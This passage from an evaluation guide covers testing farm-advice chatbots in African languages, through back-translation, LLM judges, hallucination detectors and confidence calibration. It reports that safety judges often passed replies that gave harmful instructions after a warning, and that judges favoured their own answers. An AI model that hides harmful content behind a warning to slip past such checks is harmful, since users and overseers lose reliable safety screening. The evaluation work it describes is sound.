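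| Language | SSA-COMET, no human translation | SSA-COMET, with human translation | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gikuyu | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The Hausa result of 0.43 is too weak for an evaluator to approve individual answers by their scores, partly because the raters did not agree closely with each other either. The Gikuyu result is much better, possibly because translations into Gikuyu varied more in quality and so were easier to rank.

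The study included no translation into English. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025) tested translation into English from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala in *When LLMs Struggle*. A model trained for quality estimation reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for translations from English into five Indian languages. Quality estimation may therefore work better on back-translations than the Hausa figure suggests. But that model was trained on human ratings for these same languages, and a Hausa version would need human ratings for Hausa.

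Even a good correlation reveals little about the worst errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), bilingual doctors identified nine Chinese translations of hospital instructions that could cause moderate to life-threatening harm. A quality estimation model gave two of the nine its best label, five its middle label, and only two its lowest label, which meant that the translation missed significant parts of the meaning.

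### Judging the original and judging the translation

The most direct test of back-translation is to judge the same answers twice, in the original language and in English. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, 2026) did this with LLM answers to questions about human rights. A judge model rated each answer in the original and then in English translation, on a scale from 1 (strongly rejects a restriction on rights) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

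The two sets of ratings were similar in most of the better-resourced languages. In Zulu, the translated answers appeared more favourable to restrictions, and their ratings were more extreme. No Zulu speaker checked which ratings were right, so the judge model's weakness in Zulu could explain part of the difference. In farm advice, translation could turn a conditional answer into a plain yes or no. It can also remove expressions of doubt, which matters when the evaluator is checking whether a service sounds too certain.

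The same team translated its English questions into seven languages and back, then measured how similar the results were to the originals. Zulu averaged 0.81 out of 1 for meaning, and the other six languages averaged between 0.92 and 0.96. Translation can still occasionally go badly wrong in a language with a high average. Russian averaged 0.92, but one Russian text scored 0.14, the lowest score for any text.

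Many researchers check their translator far less carefully than this. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, studied whether the reasoning that models write in different languages supports their answers. They translated the reasoning into English and had a Spanish speaker check 30 examples, 2 of which contained translation errors. That is 7%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 22%.

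They then relied on the same translator for Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. In Korean, the reasoning failed to support the answer in 8.5% to 13.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.9% to 3.1% in English. Translation errors may account for some of the Korean failures, but a check in Spanish cannot show how many. An evaluator who tests a translator on Swahili and then uses it for Gikuyu would have the same problem.

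### Why translate at all

Despite these errors, an evaluator who cannot read an answer learns far more from an imperfect translation than from none. Translation can also help software. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models 190 claims in each of several languages, along with evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. Another LLM then translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, and the models judged them again.

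| Model | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated | English claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8% | 51.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 58.4% |

Translation raised accuracy every time, but never to the English level. Llama gained much more than Qwen, which was already better at Greek and Romanian. This fits the IrokoBench result, in which translating the questions into English helped a weak model and hurt a strong one.

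Factors other than translation could explain some of the remaining gap. The English claims were a different set, so they may have been easier. Most of the claims in all these languages were also false, so a model could score higher just by answering "refuted" more often.

The hospital study is closer to an evaluator's position because people made the decisions. Mehandru and colleagues showed 65 English-speaking doctors 28 sentences from discharge instructions, with Chinese translations that none of them could read. The doctors had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a quality estimation label or a back-translation.

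Both kinds of help improved the doctors' decisions. Doctors with quality labels did better overall when the scoring also counted their confidence, while those with back-translations were better at catching the most dangerous errors. A farm service therefore has reason to read the back-translation of every pesticide answer and use quality scores to sort the rest. The doctors knew that the English original was correct, an advantage many evaluators lack.

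### Safeguards and their costs

An evaluator can make back-translation more reliable in several ways. They differ in price, and each leaves different errors behind.

| Safeguard | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated translators | A second translation, plus time to read the disagreements | Errors that only one translator hides or adds | Mistakes that both make |
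| Literal gloss | Almost nothing from an LLM, a few dollars per answer from a person | Garbled grammar and ambiguous words | Errors that an LLM repairs while glossing |
| Automatic comparison | Setup with a native speaker, then almost nothing | Changed numbers, units, negations and product names | Correct figures attached to the wrong thing |
| Quality estimation | Almost nothing | Translations that are poor throughout | One dangerous word in a good sentence |

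The second translator should come from a different developer and, ideally, be a different kind of model. For Hausa, this need not make the English much worse. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' tests, NLLB-1.3B, a small open model built only for translation, scored 67.3 from Hausa into English without extra training, while GPT-5.4 scored 69.0 without worked examples in its prompt.

Suppose that each translator independently hides 30% of the wrong answers in the earlier example, and that the evaluator flags an answer if either translation reads as wrong. Only 9% of the wrong answers would be hidden in both translations, so the evaluator would miss about 5 instead of 18. False alarms would rise from 47 to about 92, and the evaluator would have 146 flagged answers to investigate instead of 89. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because translators trained on much of the same text will share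 some mistakes.

Software can make the first comparison and leave the evaluator to read only the suspicious cases. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compares two ways to choose which English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language, a person should review. One translates the English back into Pali and measures how much of the original wording is lost. The other combines how novel the source text is with how much the translation differs from rival translations.

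Reviewing the 20% of translations that the first method scored worst caught 139 major errors, or 67% of the total. Doing the same with the second method caught 147, or 71%. The two methods had 128 of these errors in common, so running both would have added little. About three-quarters of the translations selected by the methods had no major error, even though the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with risky texts. A farm service with fewer errors would get a larger share of false alarms.

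A literal gloss translates each word in its original order without smoothing the English. The translator should mark a word as unknown or ambiguous instead of guessing. A gloss can let an English reader see at once that something has gone wrong. In the hospital study, for example, a person's close translation of one of the dangerous Chinese translations began "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure". An LLM can produce a gloss cheaply, but it may tidy the text despite instructions not to, and nobody appears to have tested how often that happens in Hausa or Bambara.

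Having a person translate the answers is safer, and a small sample need not be expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues paid $700 to have 1,500 news sentences translated, or about 47 cents each, so a ten-sentence answer would cost roughly $5. Technical text takes longer to translate. When Abdulmumin and colleagues first tried to have full scientific papers translated, the translators reported needing up to ten times as long as for ordinary text.

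Automatic comparison works best on the text the farmer receives, before translation, which can correct its errors. An evaluator who knows no Hausa can still see whether the figure 60 appears in a Hausa answer. Software can collect every number in the English draft and look for the same numbers in the Hausa. It can also reuse the local product names and units collected for the red lines, but a native speaker has to add the Hausa words for numbers and the ways Hausa expresses "not" and "must". If there is no English draft, the software can compare the answer with the reference answer or the retrieved passage.

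Oksanen's simple rule check caught the number and unit errors planted in the manuals, including those that the trained back-translator might have hidden. It also flagged harmless rewording. A basic rule would treat "two weeks" and "14 days" as different, for example. Oksanen also trained a model to compare the English with the translation and report differences. The model found most of the planted errors but was weak on units, so the simple rules are worth running alongside it.

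These rules don't check what each number refers to. Suppose the draft recommends 60 kg of urea at 21 days and 30 kg at 45 days, and the Hausa version swaps the two amounts. The answer still passes because all four numbers are present. Negation is even harder to check, because the "not" may be in the text but attached to the wrong instruction. A native speaker testing the software should therefore plant swapped amounts and misplaced negations, as well as missing amounts and negations.

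Quality estimation is most useful for deciding what to read first. It can give a good score to a sentence with one fatal error, so answers about chemicals should always go through the other checks, however high they score. The Galen study suggests a further filter that needs no translation. Software can count how many words in the Hausa answer are rare or missing in a large collection of Hausa text, and send the answers with the most such words to a native speaker. Misspellings and unusual brand names would both raise the count, and a translator has to guess at both.

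## Using language models as judges and hallucination detectors

Even when software flags the suspicious answers, a busy service produces more text than an evaluator can read in translation. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's answers. The judge can process Hausa without translation and costs little per answer. But an evaluator who can't read Hausa can't tell whether the scores are right, and the judge was probably trained on as little Hausa text as the chatbot was.

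### What a judge receives and returns

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu describe the usual instructions for a judge, which include a role, a rubric that defines a good answer, and a format for the reply. Software then adds the question, the answer and any source text. The judge returns "correct" or "incorrect", or a grade from 1 to 5, often with a sentence of explanation.

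A farm service might send the judge a Hausa question about urea, the chatbot's Hausa reply and the agronomists' reference answer in English. The judge might return "incorrect" with the explanation that the reply gives 600 kg per hectare where the reference gives 60 kg. An evaluator who reads no Hausa can confirm this by finding "600" in the reply, but a verdict of "correct" gives them no specific error to look for.

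There is little research on LLM judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research. Of 650 papers on LLM judges, only 33 used one in a multilingual or low-resource setting. The only sub-Saharan African languages in those 33 papers were Swahili, Yoruba and Maasai.

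Twenty-three of the 33 papers compared the judge with people, or with labels known to be correct, in at least one language. Eight made no comparison. In one of these, GPT-4o chose between answers in 18 languages, including Swahili, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. Another team built a judge for five languages but compared it with people only in English.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

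A judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two, and picking seems to be easier. In one study from the survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) had both GPT-4 and people judge answers in ten Indian languages. They measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.49 when GPT-4 compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored them one at a time.

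Comparing replies helps a team choose between two models, but it can't show that either model is safe. If both replies give ten times the right dose, the judge will still pick a winner. The order of the replies can also affect the result. Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven replies to the same prompt five times, shuffling them each time, and only 8.4% of the top-ranked replies kept the same rank all five times. A team should therefore run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

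Judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. NaijaFacts is open to the second bias because Claude Opus 5 marked its own answers along with the others. While developing a multilingual test, Raju and colleagues (2024) noticed that their judges tended to prefer English replies even when the user had asked for another language. A Bambara chatbot that kept switching to English might score well with such a judge.

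A reference answer usually helps an LLM judge. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) trained judges for six languages, including Hindi and Telugu, and compared their marks with GPT-4o's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 to 0.75 with a reference answer and 0.63 to 0.68 without one. References in the language of the answers did no better than English ones, which helps a team whose agronomists write in English. But these figures show agreement with another LLM, so shared mistakes would raise kappa.

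The survey cites other work reporting that judges sometimes ignore the reference answer and rely on what they learned in training. This is a particular risk for pesticide rules, which change every few years. A judge trained on old pesticide labels may approve a product that is ruled out in the reference answer.

### The same answers in different languages

A good judge should give the same mark to the same answer in any language. Fu and Liu tested this by having five models judge parallel translations of answers already known to be correct. The answers covered five tasks and 25 languages, although Swahili appeared only in the maths questions. Agreement across languages averaged a kappa of about 0.3, and one model's maths verdicts in Telugu were almost unrelated to its verdicts in English.

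| Task | GPT-4o: answers accepted | GPT-4o: kappa | Llama 3.3 70B: answers accepted | Llama 3.3 70B: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 79.0% | 0.07 |
| Maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 64.3% | 0.10 |
| Translation | 85.9% | 0.17 | 53.6% | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 79.9% | 0.37 | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 59.8% | 0.23 |

A kappa of 0.3 may not be as bad as it sounds. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) that kappa falls towards zero when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even if the judge is highly consistent. Suppose a judge accepts 98 of 100 correct answers in English and 98 of the same 100 in Swahili, but rejects a different two each time. The verdicts match on 96 answers, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because random verdicts with the same totals would match about as often.

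This can explain some, but not all, of the low scores. Llama rejected almost half of the correct translations, which is poor judging regardless of the kappa score.

A bigger limitation for a farm service is that Fu and Liu used only correct answers. Their test measures how often a judge rejects a good answer but not how often it accepts a dangerous one, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%.

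Two of their findings are still useful for designing a judge. Yes-or-no verdicts were generally more consistent across languages than grades from 1 to 5. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

Fu and Liu also recommend taking a majority vote of three open models when a team doesn't know which judge to trust. The vote was usually much more consistent than the worst of the three, but it did better than the best on only two of the five tasks with yes-or-no verdicts and on none of the tasks with grades. A vote therefore makes sense before a team has tested its judges. Once the team knows which one works in Hausa, adding two weaker judges could make the results worse.

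### Translating the instructions or the answer

A judge scoring answers in Hausa can be given its instructions in Hausa or in English. Mehrabi and colleagues tested instructions in the language of the text as one of nine ways to prompt a judge, using four open models, 27 languages and more than a million scores. Most of the texts were good ones written by people. The table shows how the average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed when the instructions were in the language of the text instead of English.

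| Judge | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −1.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.19 | +1.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.19 | −0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.07 | −0.06 |

The texts stayed the same, so the changes of more than a point came entirely from the instructions. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, and bad Hausa in the prompt may have caused part of the drop for Aya. A team that can't read Hausa would have the same problem writing its own Hausa prompt, but it could at least check instructions in English.

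In one study, judges agreed less with human scores when they had to translate the text into English before marking it. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four judges on about 12,600 machine translations into 11 African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. With English instructions and a note not to penalise other languages, the correlations between the judges' scores and human scores were between 0.33 and 0.41. When the judges had to translate first, the correlations fell for all four, to between 0.24 and 0.33.

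Translating first probably hides bad wording from the judge, as back-translation can from a human reader. The drop may be smaller for farm advice, where the dose matters more than the style. The judges also translated the text themselves, and a separate, stronger translator might have helped.

The best correlation in this test was only about 0.46. SSA-COMET, a much smaller quality-estimation model trained on African languages, reached 0.43 for Hausa in its own test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason to try cheaper tools before paying for an LLM judge.

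The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of prompt did. A prompt that improved one judge could make another worse, so a team that changes its judge has to test the prompt again.

### A judge and agronomists on farm questions

The AIEP initiative compared an LLM judge with agronomists on farm advice, using its 114 English questions. Collis and colleagues found that the judge's average ratings were close to the agronomists', though sometimes slightly lower. But its ratings of individual replies had only low to medium correlations with theirs. Methods that count shared words or compare the texts as vectors did worse.

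A judge can estimate the share of dangerous replies correctly and still fail to identify which ones are dangerous. Suppose agronomists find five dangerous replies among 100, and the judge flags five others. Both would rate 95% of the replies as safe, but withholding the ones the judge flagged would still let all five dangerous replies reach farmers.

The AIEP comparison may make the judge look weaker than it is, because the agronomists rated nearly all the replies highly and correlations tend to be low when marks barely vary. Collis and colleagues conclude that a judge can replace experts for a broad assessment, perhaps even without reference answers, but that detecting finer differences requires more precise tests. They did not test the judge in Swahili or Hindi.

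### Ten languages and two old models

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model judge with human reviewers in ten languages. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They translated all or part of a set of about 700 English prompts into each of nine other languages, including Telugu and Swahili, which produced more than 6,000 translated prompts.

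The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both now old models, answered them. A third model then judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and reviewers at the institutes did the same.

On average, reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Replies in other languages were generally slightly less safe than those in English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories.

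| Language | Judge and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili, Malay, Cantonese, English | 5% or less |

These rates don't follow the amount of text available for training, since the judge disagreed with people more often in French than in Kiswahili. Some of the differences may come from the reviewers. Four reviewers in Korea often disagreed with one another, and one changed their marks on a second reading. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and the results come from a single run.

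A low disagreement rate can also hide serious failures. The Japanese team published full counts for 800 replies, 400 from each model. Added together, they show what the judge missed:

| | Reviewers: acceptable | Reviewers: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, but it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable replies (53%). A judge that approved every reply would have agreed 86% of the time. For a farm service, the most important figure is therefore the share of harmful replies the judge catches, which overall agreement doesn't show.

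In the same counts, all 52 of the judge's rejections were correct. If a Hausa judge behaved the same way, a team could act on its rejections and concentrate on checking the replies it accepted. But the Kenyan team found both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, so a team can't assume this for Swahili.

Overall, the judge counted more replies as refusals than the reviewers did, but it recorded no refusal for a Kiswahili reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). It also rejected some replies that the reviewers thought were safe. When a user asked what to do after someone had hacked their online tax account, the model explained how to view the account's transactions. The judge marked this reply as unacceptable, although its main fault was that it didn't answer the question.

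The low disagreement rate for Kiswahili is weak evidence that the judge works well in that language because, according to the Japanese team, reviewers could see the judge's verdict when they gave their own. Seeing the verdict first may incline reviewers to accept it, so a farm service should hide the judge's verdicts from its native-speaker reviewers.

#### Warnings followed by harmful instructions

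The judge and the reviewer disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these replies. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the reviewer rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

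Vij and colleagues report this pattern in Kiswahili, Telugu, Cantonese, Malay and Mandarin, and in some English replies. A Kiswahili reply to a request for illegal instructions gave some of the steps before explaining that they were against the law.

The same problem can occur in farm advice. A reply might begin "Always read the label and wear gloves" and then give ten times the right dose. The warning is sound, but it doesn't correct the dose. A team could have the judge first list every action the farmer is told to take, then grade each one while ignoring the warnings. Nobody in the exercise tested this method, so the team would need to check that it works in the farmer's language.

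#### Gibberish and mixed languages

Meaningless replies were more common in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. When someone asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was another person's parent, the model replied with barely translatable text about an American village and a film career. Some Kiswahili replies repeated the question, answered a different one or were entirely in English.

Safety ratings don't clearly cover unintelligible replies. Gibberish about pesticides contains no dangerous dose, so a judge might call it acceptable even though the farmer learns nothing. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise. A farm service needs a separate label for replies that a farmer couldn't understand, because otherwise its safety score could improve as its Hausa gets worse.

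### Detecting invented claims

A hallucination detector looks only for invented claims, which makes its job narrower than a judge's. The four main approaches need different kinds of access to the chatbot.

The simplest method is to check the reply against its sources. Software splits the reply into single facts, as DG-EVAL does, and looks for each one in the retrieved passages. This method needs only the reply and the passages, so it works with any chatbot. If the passages are in English and the reply is in Hausa, the checker has to compare facts across languages. Shah's test of small models on Greek and Romanian claims showed that this can fail badly. The method also misses errors in the sources themselves, such as the banned pesticide in the old manual.

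Another approach is to ask the same question several times. If a chatbot gives the neem oil dose as 3 ml per litre in one reply, 10 ml in the next and 5 ml in a third, it is probably guessing. The method needs no access to the model's workings, but the evaluator has to pay for every repeat, and the chatbot's settings must allow its answers to vary. It misses any false claim that the model makes every time, such as one that a RAG system keeps retrieving from the same outdated manual.

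An evaluator can similarly compare answers across languages by asking a question in English and in Hausa, translating the Hausa reply and looking for differences. A difference shows an error, which could be in either answer or in the translation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in both languages. An evaluator learns little from this method about an English-pivot system, which first writes both answers in English.

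The last approach uses the model's internal activity. As an LLM processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Researchers collect these numbers for answers they know to be true or false and train a second program to tell true answers from false ones.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) presents a detector of this kind. It runs the question and answer through an open model, summarises the activity of the model's layers from first to last, and then estimates whether the answer is invented.

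| Approach | What the evaluator needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against sources | The reply and the passages | Errors in the sources |
| Repeating the question | Permission to ask many times | Errors the model makes every time |
| Comparing languages | The service in two languages and a translator | Errors found in both languages |
| Reading internal activity | A model running on the team's own computers and labelled examples | Errors unlike those in the examples |

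Alvi and colleagues tested their detector, MultiHaluDet, against several others in English. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen invented answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. On HaluEval, a standard set of true and invented answers, MultiHaluDet scored over 98%. Methods that compare repeated answers by their wording or meaning scored between 58% and 63%, and methods based on the probability of each word did no better than guessing.

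### How detection changes from English to Amharic

To test other languages, Alvi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the questions and answers into French, Bengali and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. The table gives the AUROC on HaluEval when Mistral-7B, an old open model, processes the text.

| Language | MultiHaluDet | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 95.4% |
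| French | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Bengali | 89.1% | 78.4% |
| Amharic | 78.5% | 62.3% |

On a second set of questions, MultiHaluDet scored 75.8% in Amharic, while the next-best detector scored 54.1%, barely above guessing. A team that chose that detector for its English results would have had little reason to expect such a low score in Amharic.

The drop from 98.4% to 78.5% would greatly increase the number of good answers flagged by mistake. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 60 of them wrong, and assume the warning scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 48 of the 60 wrong answers, the English detector would also flag about 13 good ones, while the Amharic detector would flag about 370. A native Amharic speaker would have to read more than 400 flagged answers to find the 48 wrong ones.

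Even these scores may be too high. In the second set of questions, the true answers came from the original dataset, while a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the false ones. A detector could do well by recognising Gemma's style without detecting falsehood at all. In a real service, the same chatbot writes both the true and the false answers.

Some of the drop in Amharic may also come from faulty test questions. Alvi and colleagues include native Bengali speakers, who checked the Bengali translations directly. For Amharic, they relied on translating samples back into English, which can hide mistakes.

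Alvi and colleagues note that their method doesn't work directly on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because their owners don't release the models' internal activity. Their experiment suggests a partial way around this, since it ran false answers generated by Gemma through Mistral and LLaMA. A team could run a closed chatbot's Hausa replies through an open model in the same way. But the open model would have to handle Hausa well, and the team would need Hausa answers that native speakers had already marked as true or false.

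### Testing a judge before relying on it

Nearly all the judges and detectors in these studies run on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be much better at reading Hausa or Swahili. A team can check this with a small test of its own. The test should include wrong answers, which Fu and Liu's test lacked.

To test the judge, an agronomist and a native speaker could prepare 50 good Hausa answers and a harmful copy of each. One copy might give ten times the right dose, another might leave out a "not", and another might recommend a banned product after a sensible warning. The judge then marks all 100 unlabelled answers. If it catches 45 of the 50 harmful ones, its true catch rate for errors like these is probably between 78% and 97%. The team should also count how many good answers it rejects.

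Planted errors are often tidier than real ones, so native speakers should also mark some of the chatbot's real replies. According to the checklist in the survey of 33 papers, teams should compare the judge with people in every language they use it for and report the uncertainty for each. They should also try more than one judge and record the human raters' language skills and expertise. Recording both matters for farm advice because a rater may be fluent in Hausa without knowing the right dose, or may be an agronomist who doesn't know Hausa.

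### What to automate and what to give a native speaker

A team can already automate the judgments that depend on facts it can write down, but the other judgments need someone who understands the reply as a farmer would.

| Judgment | Who or what should make it |
|---|---|
| Is the reply in the right language? | Software, with occasional checks for similar languages |
| Does it name a banned product or a dose above the limit? | Software with a list of local names and units |
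| Does it cover the facts in the reference answer? | An LLM judge that has passed a test in that language |
| Which of two models gives better answers overall? | An LLM judge, with native speakers checking a sample |
| Is a pesticide answer safe to follow? | A native speaker who knows farming, after the automatic checks |
| Does "not" apply to the right instruction? | A native speaker |
| Would a farmer understand the reply? | A native speaker, preferably listening to the audio |

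The third and fourth rows depend on the judge passing its test. A judge that works in Hausa may fail in Bambara, so each language needs its own test. Until a judge has passed, its marks are useful only for deciding which replies a person should read first. Native speakers should also read a random sample of the replies the judge accepted, because those reach farmers with no further check.

Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The team should keep the 100 test answers private and run them again after every update, because a new version can be better in English and worse in Hausa.

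## Checking whether the system sounds surer than it should

Marking answers right or wrong shows how often a service makes mistakes, but not how sure its answers sound. A farmer hears one answer at a time and has to decide from its wording whether to act on it or ask someone else first, so a wrong answer is more dangerous when it sounds certain. An evaluator who reads no Hausa can measure some of this certainty in English, but only a Hausa speaker can tell how sure the final answer sounds.

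### From the model's probability to the farmer's ear

Suppose a farmer reports yellow maize leaves and the model internally assigns a 55% probability to a nitrogen shortage. Its English draft is "This is probably a nitrogen shortage," which already sounds somewhat surer than 55%. The translation software then drops "probably", and a synthetic voice reads the Hausa sentence in the same steady tone as every other sentence, so the farmer hears the diagnosis as a fact.

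The model's confidence, the wording of its English draft and the audio the farmer hears each need a separate check. An LLM calculates a probability for each word or part of a word it might write next, and a developer can read these probabilities from some models. Many suppliers of closed models don't release them, so the developer may have to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. An evaluator can judge the wording of the English draft, but someone has to listen to the audio to know what the farmer hears.

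### Calibration and the overconfidence rate

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

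ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Take 100 answers with two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 66.7% | 23.3 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55.0% | 5.0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.16. The model is overconfident in both groups, but it would have the same ECE if it were underconfident by the same amounts, so the evaluator should also report the direction of the gap.

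The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. If the 60 answers with 90% confidence all use strong wording and 20 are wrong, the rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. This measure doesn't require probabilities, so it works with any service. A native speaker sorts the replies by how sure they sound, and an agronomist marks them right or wrong.

A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, a randomly chosen right answer has only a 56% chance of having a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. If a developer relabeled the 90% answers as 67% and the 60% answers as 55%, the ECE would fall to almost zero, but the same 20 wrong answers would still be among the 60 most confident.

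### Confidence in African languages

The best evidence on African languages is *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which covers 16 of them, including Hausa and Swahili but not Bambara or Gikuyu. Grimbly tested seven open models on IrokoBench's general-knowledge questions and compared their internal probabilities with the confidence percentages they output when prompted.

| Measure | English | African languages |
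|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 69% | 35% |
| ECE, internal probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| ECE, stated percentage | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, internal probability | 82% | 60% |
| The same, stated percentage | 71% | 54% |

In the African languages, the stated confidence percentages were close to useless for picking out wrong answers. Digital Green's experts review low-confidence answers first, but with percentages this uninformative, they would not find many more errors than in a random sample.

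Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%, so the models' poor ranking accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100%, and their low accuracy for the rest. Recalibrating the probabilities cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share at 7.5%, because it didn't change the order of the answers.

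The cause is less clear. When Grimbly compared the African results with only the hardest English questions, the gap in ranking almost disappeared, so models may be poor at judging their own answers to any question they find hard. The consequence for a farm service is the same whether the cause is language or difficulty. Translating the questions into English closed only about a quarter of the gap that remained at equal English difficulty.

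These were multiple-choice questions, and the largest models had 32 billion parameters, so a current commercial model may do much better. Results may also differ for free-text answers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that internal probabilities were the best-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions in seven widely used languages. But in a smaller test with free-text answers, internal probabilities had an ECE of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for the models' own expressions of doubt. The probability a model assigns to a sentence partly reflects how ordinary the wording is, so a sentence that gives the wrong dose can still get a high probability.

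*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training made models overconfident, but not more accurate, in low-resource languages absent from the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on English farm advice should therefore measure its confidence in Hausa again.

### How far people rely on confident wording

Overconfident wording matters only if people act on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured both how confidently models worded their answers and how much people relied on them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages: English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten example answers, half confident and half doubtful, to get the models to add phrases such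 as "I think it's" or "It's definitely". Each model answered the full set three times, with different examples each time.

Three speakers of each language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers. Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

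The team then recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. They excluded Mandarin because the models produced too few phrases expressing doubt in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. On average, they relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time.

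| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers wrong, Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Strongly worded answers wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often a strongly worded answer is both wrong and believed. For GPT-4o the estimate was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese, and for the smaller Llama model in Japanese it was 55%. The estimate depends on people relying on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, and it combines results from exam questions and geography trivia.

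The overconfidence rate also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The smaller Llama model got 63% of all the French questions wrong, and 63% of its strongly worded French answers were wrong too, so its strong wording was almost no guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-4o got 24% of all the French questions wrong but only 16% of those it answered strongly, so its strong wording was somewhat informative. Evaluators should always report the overconfidence rate with the overall error rate.

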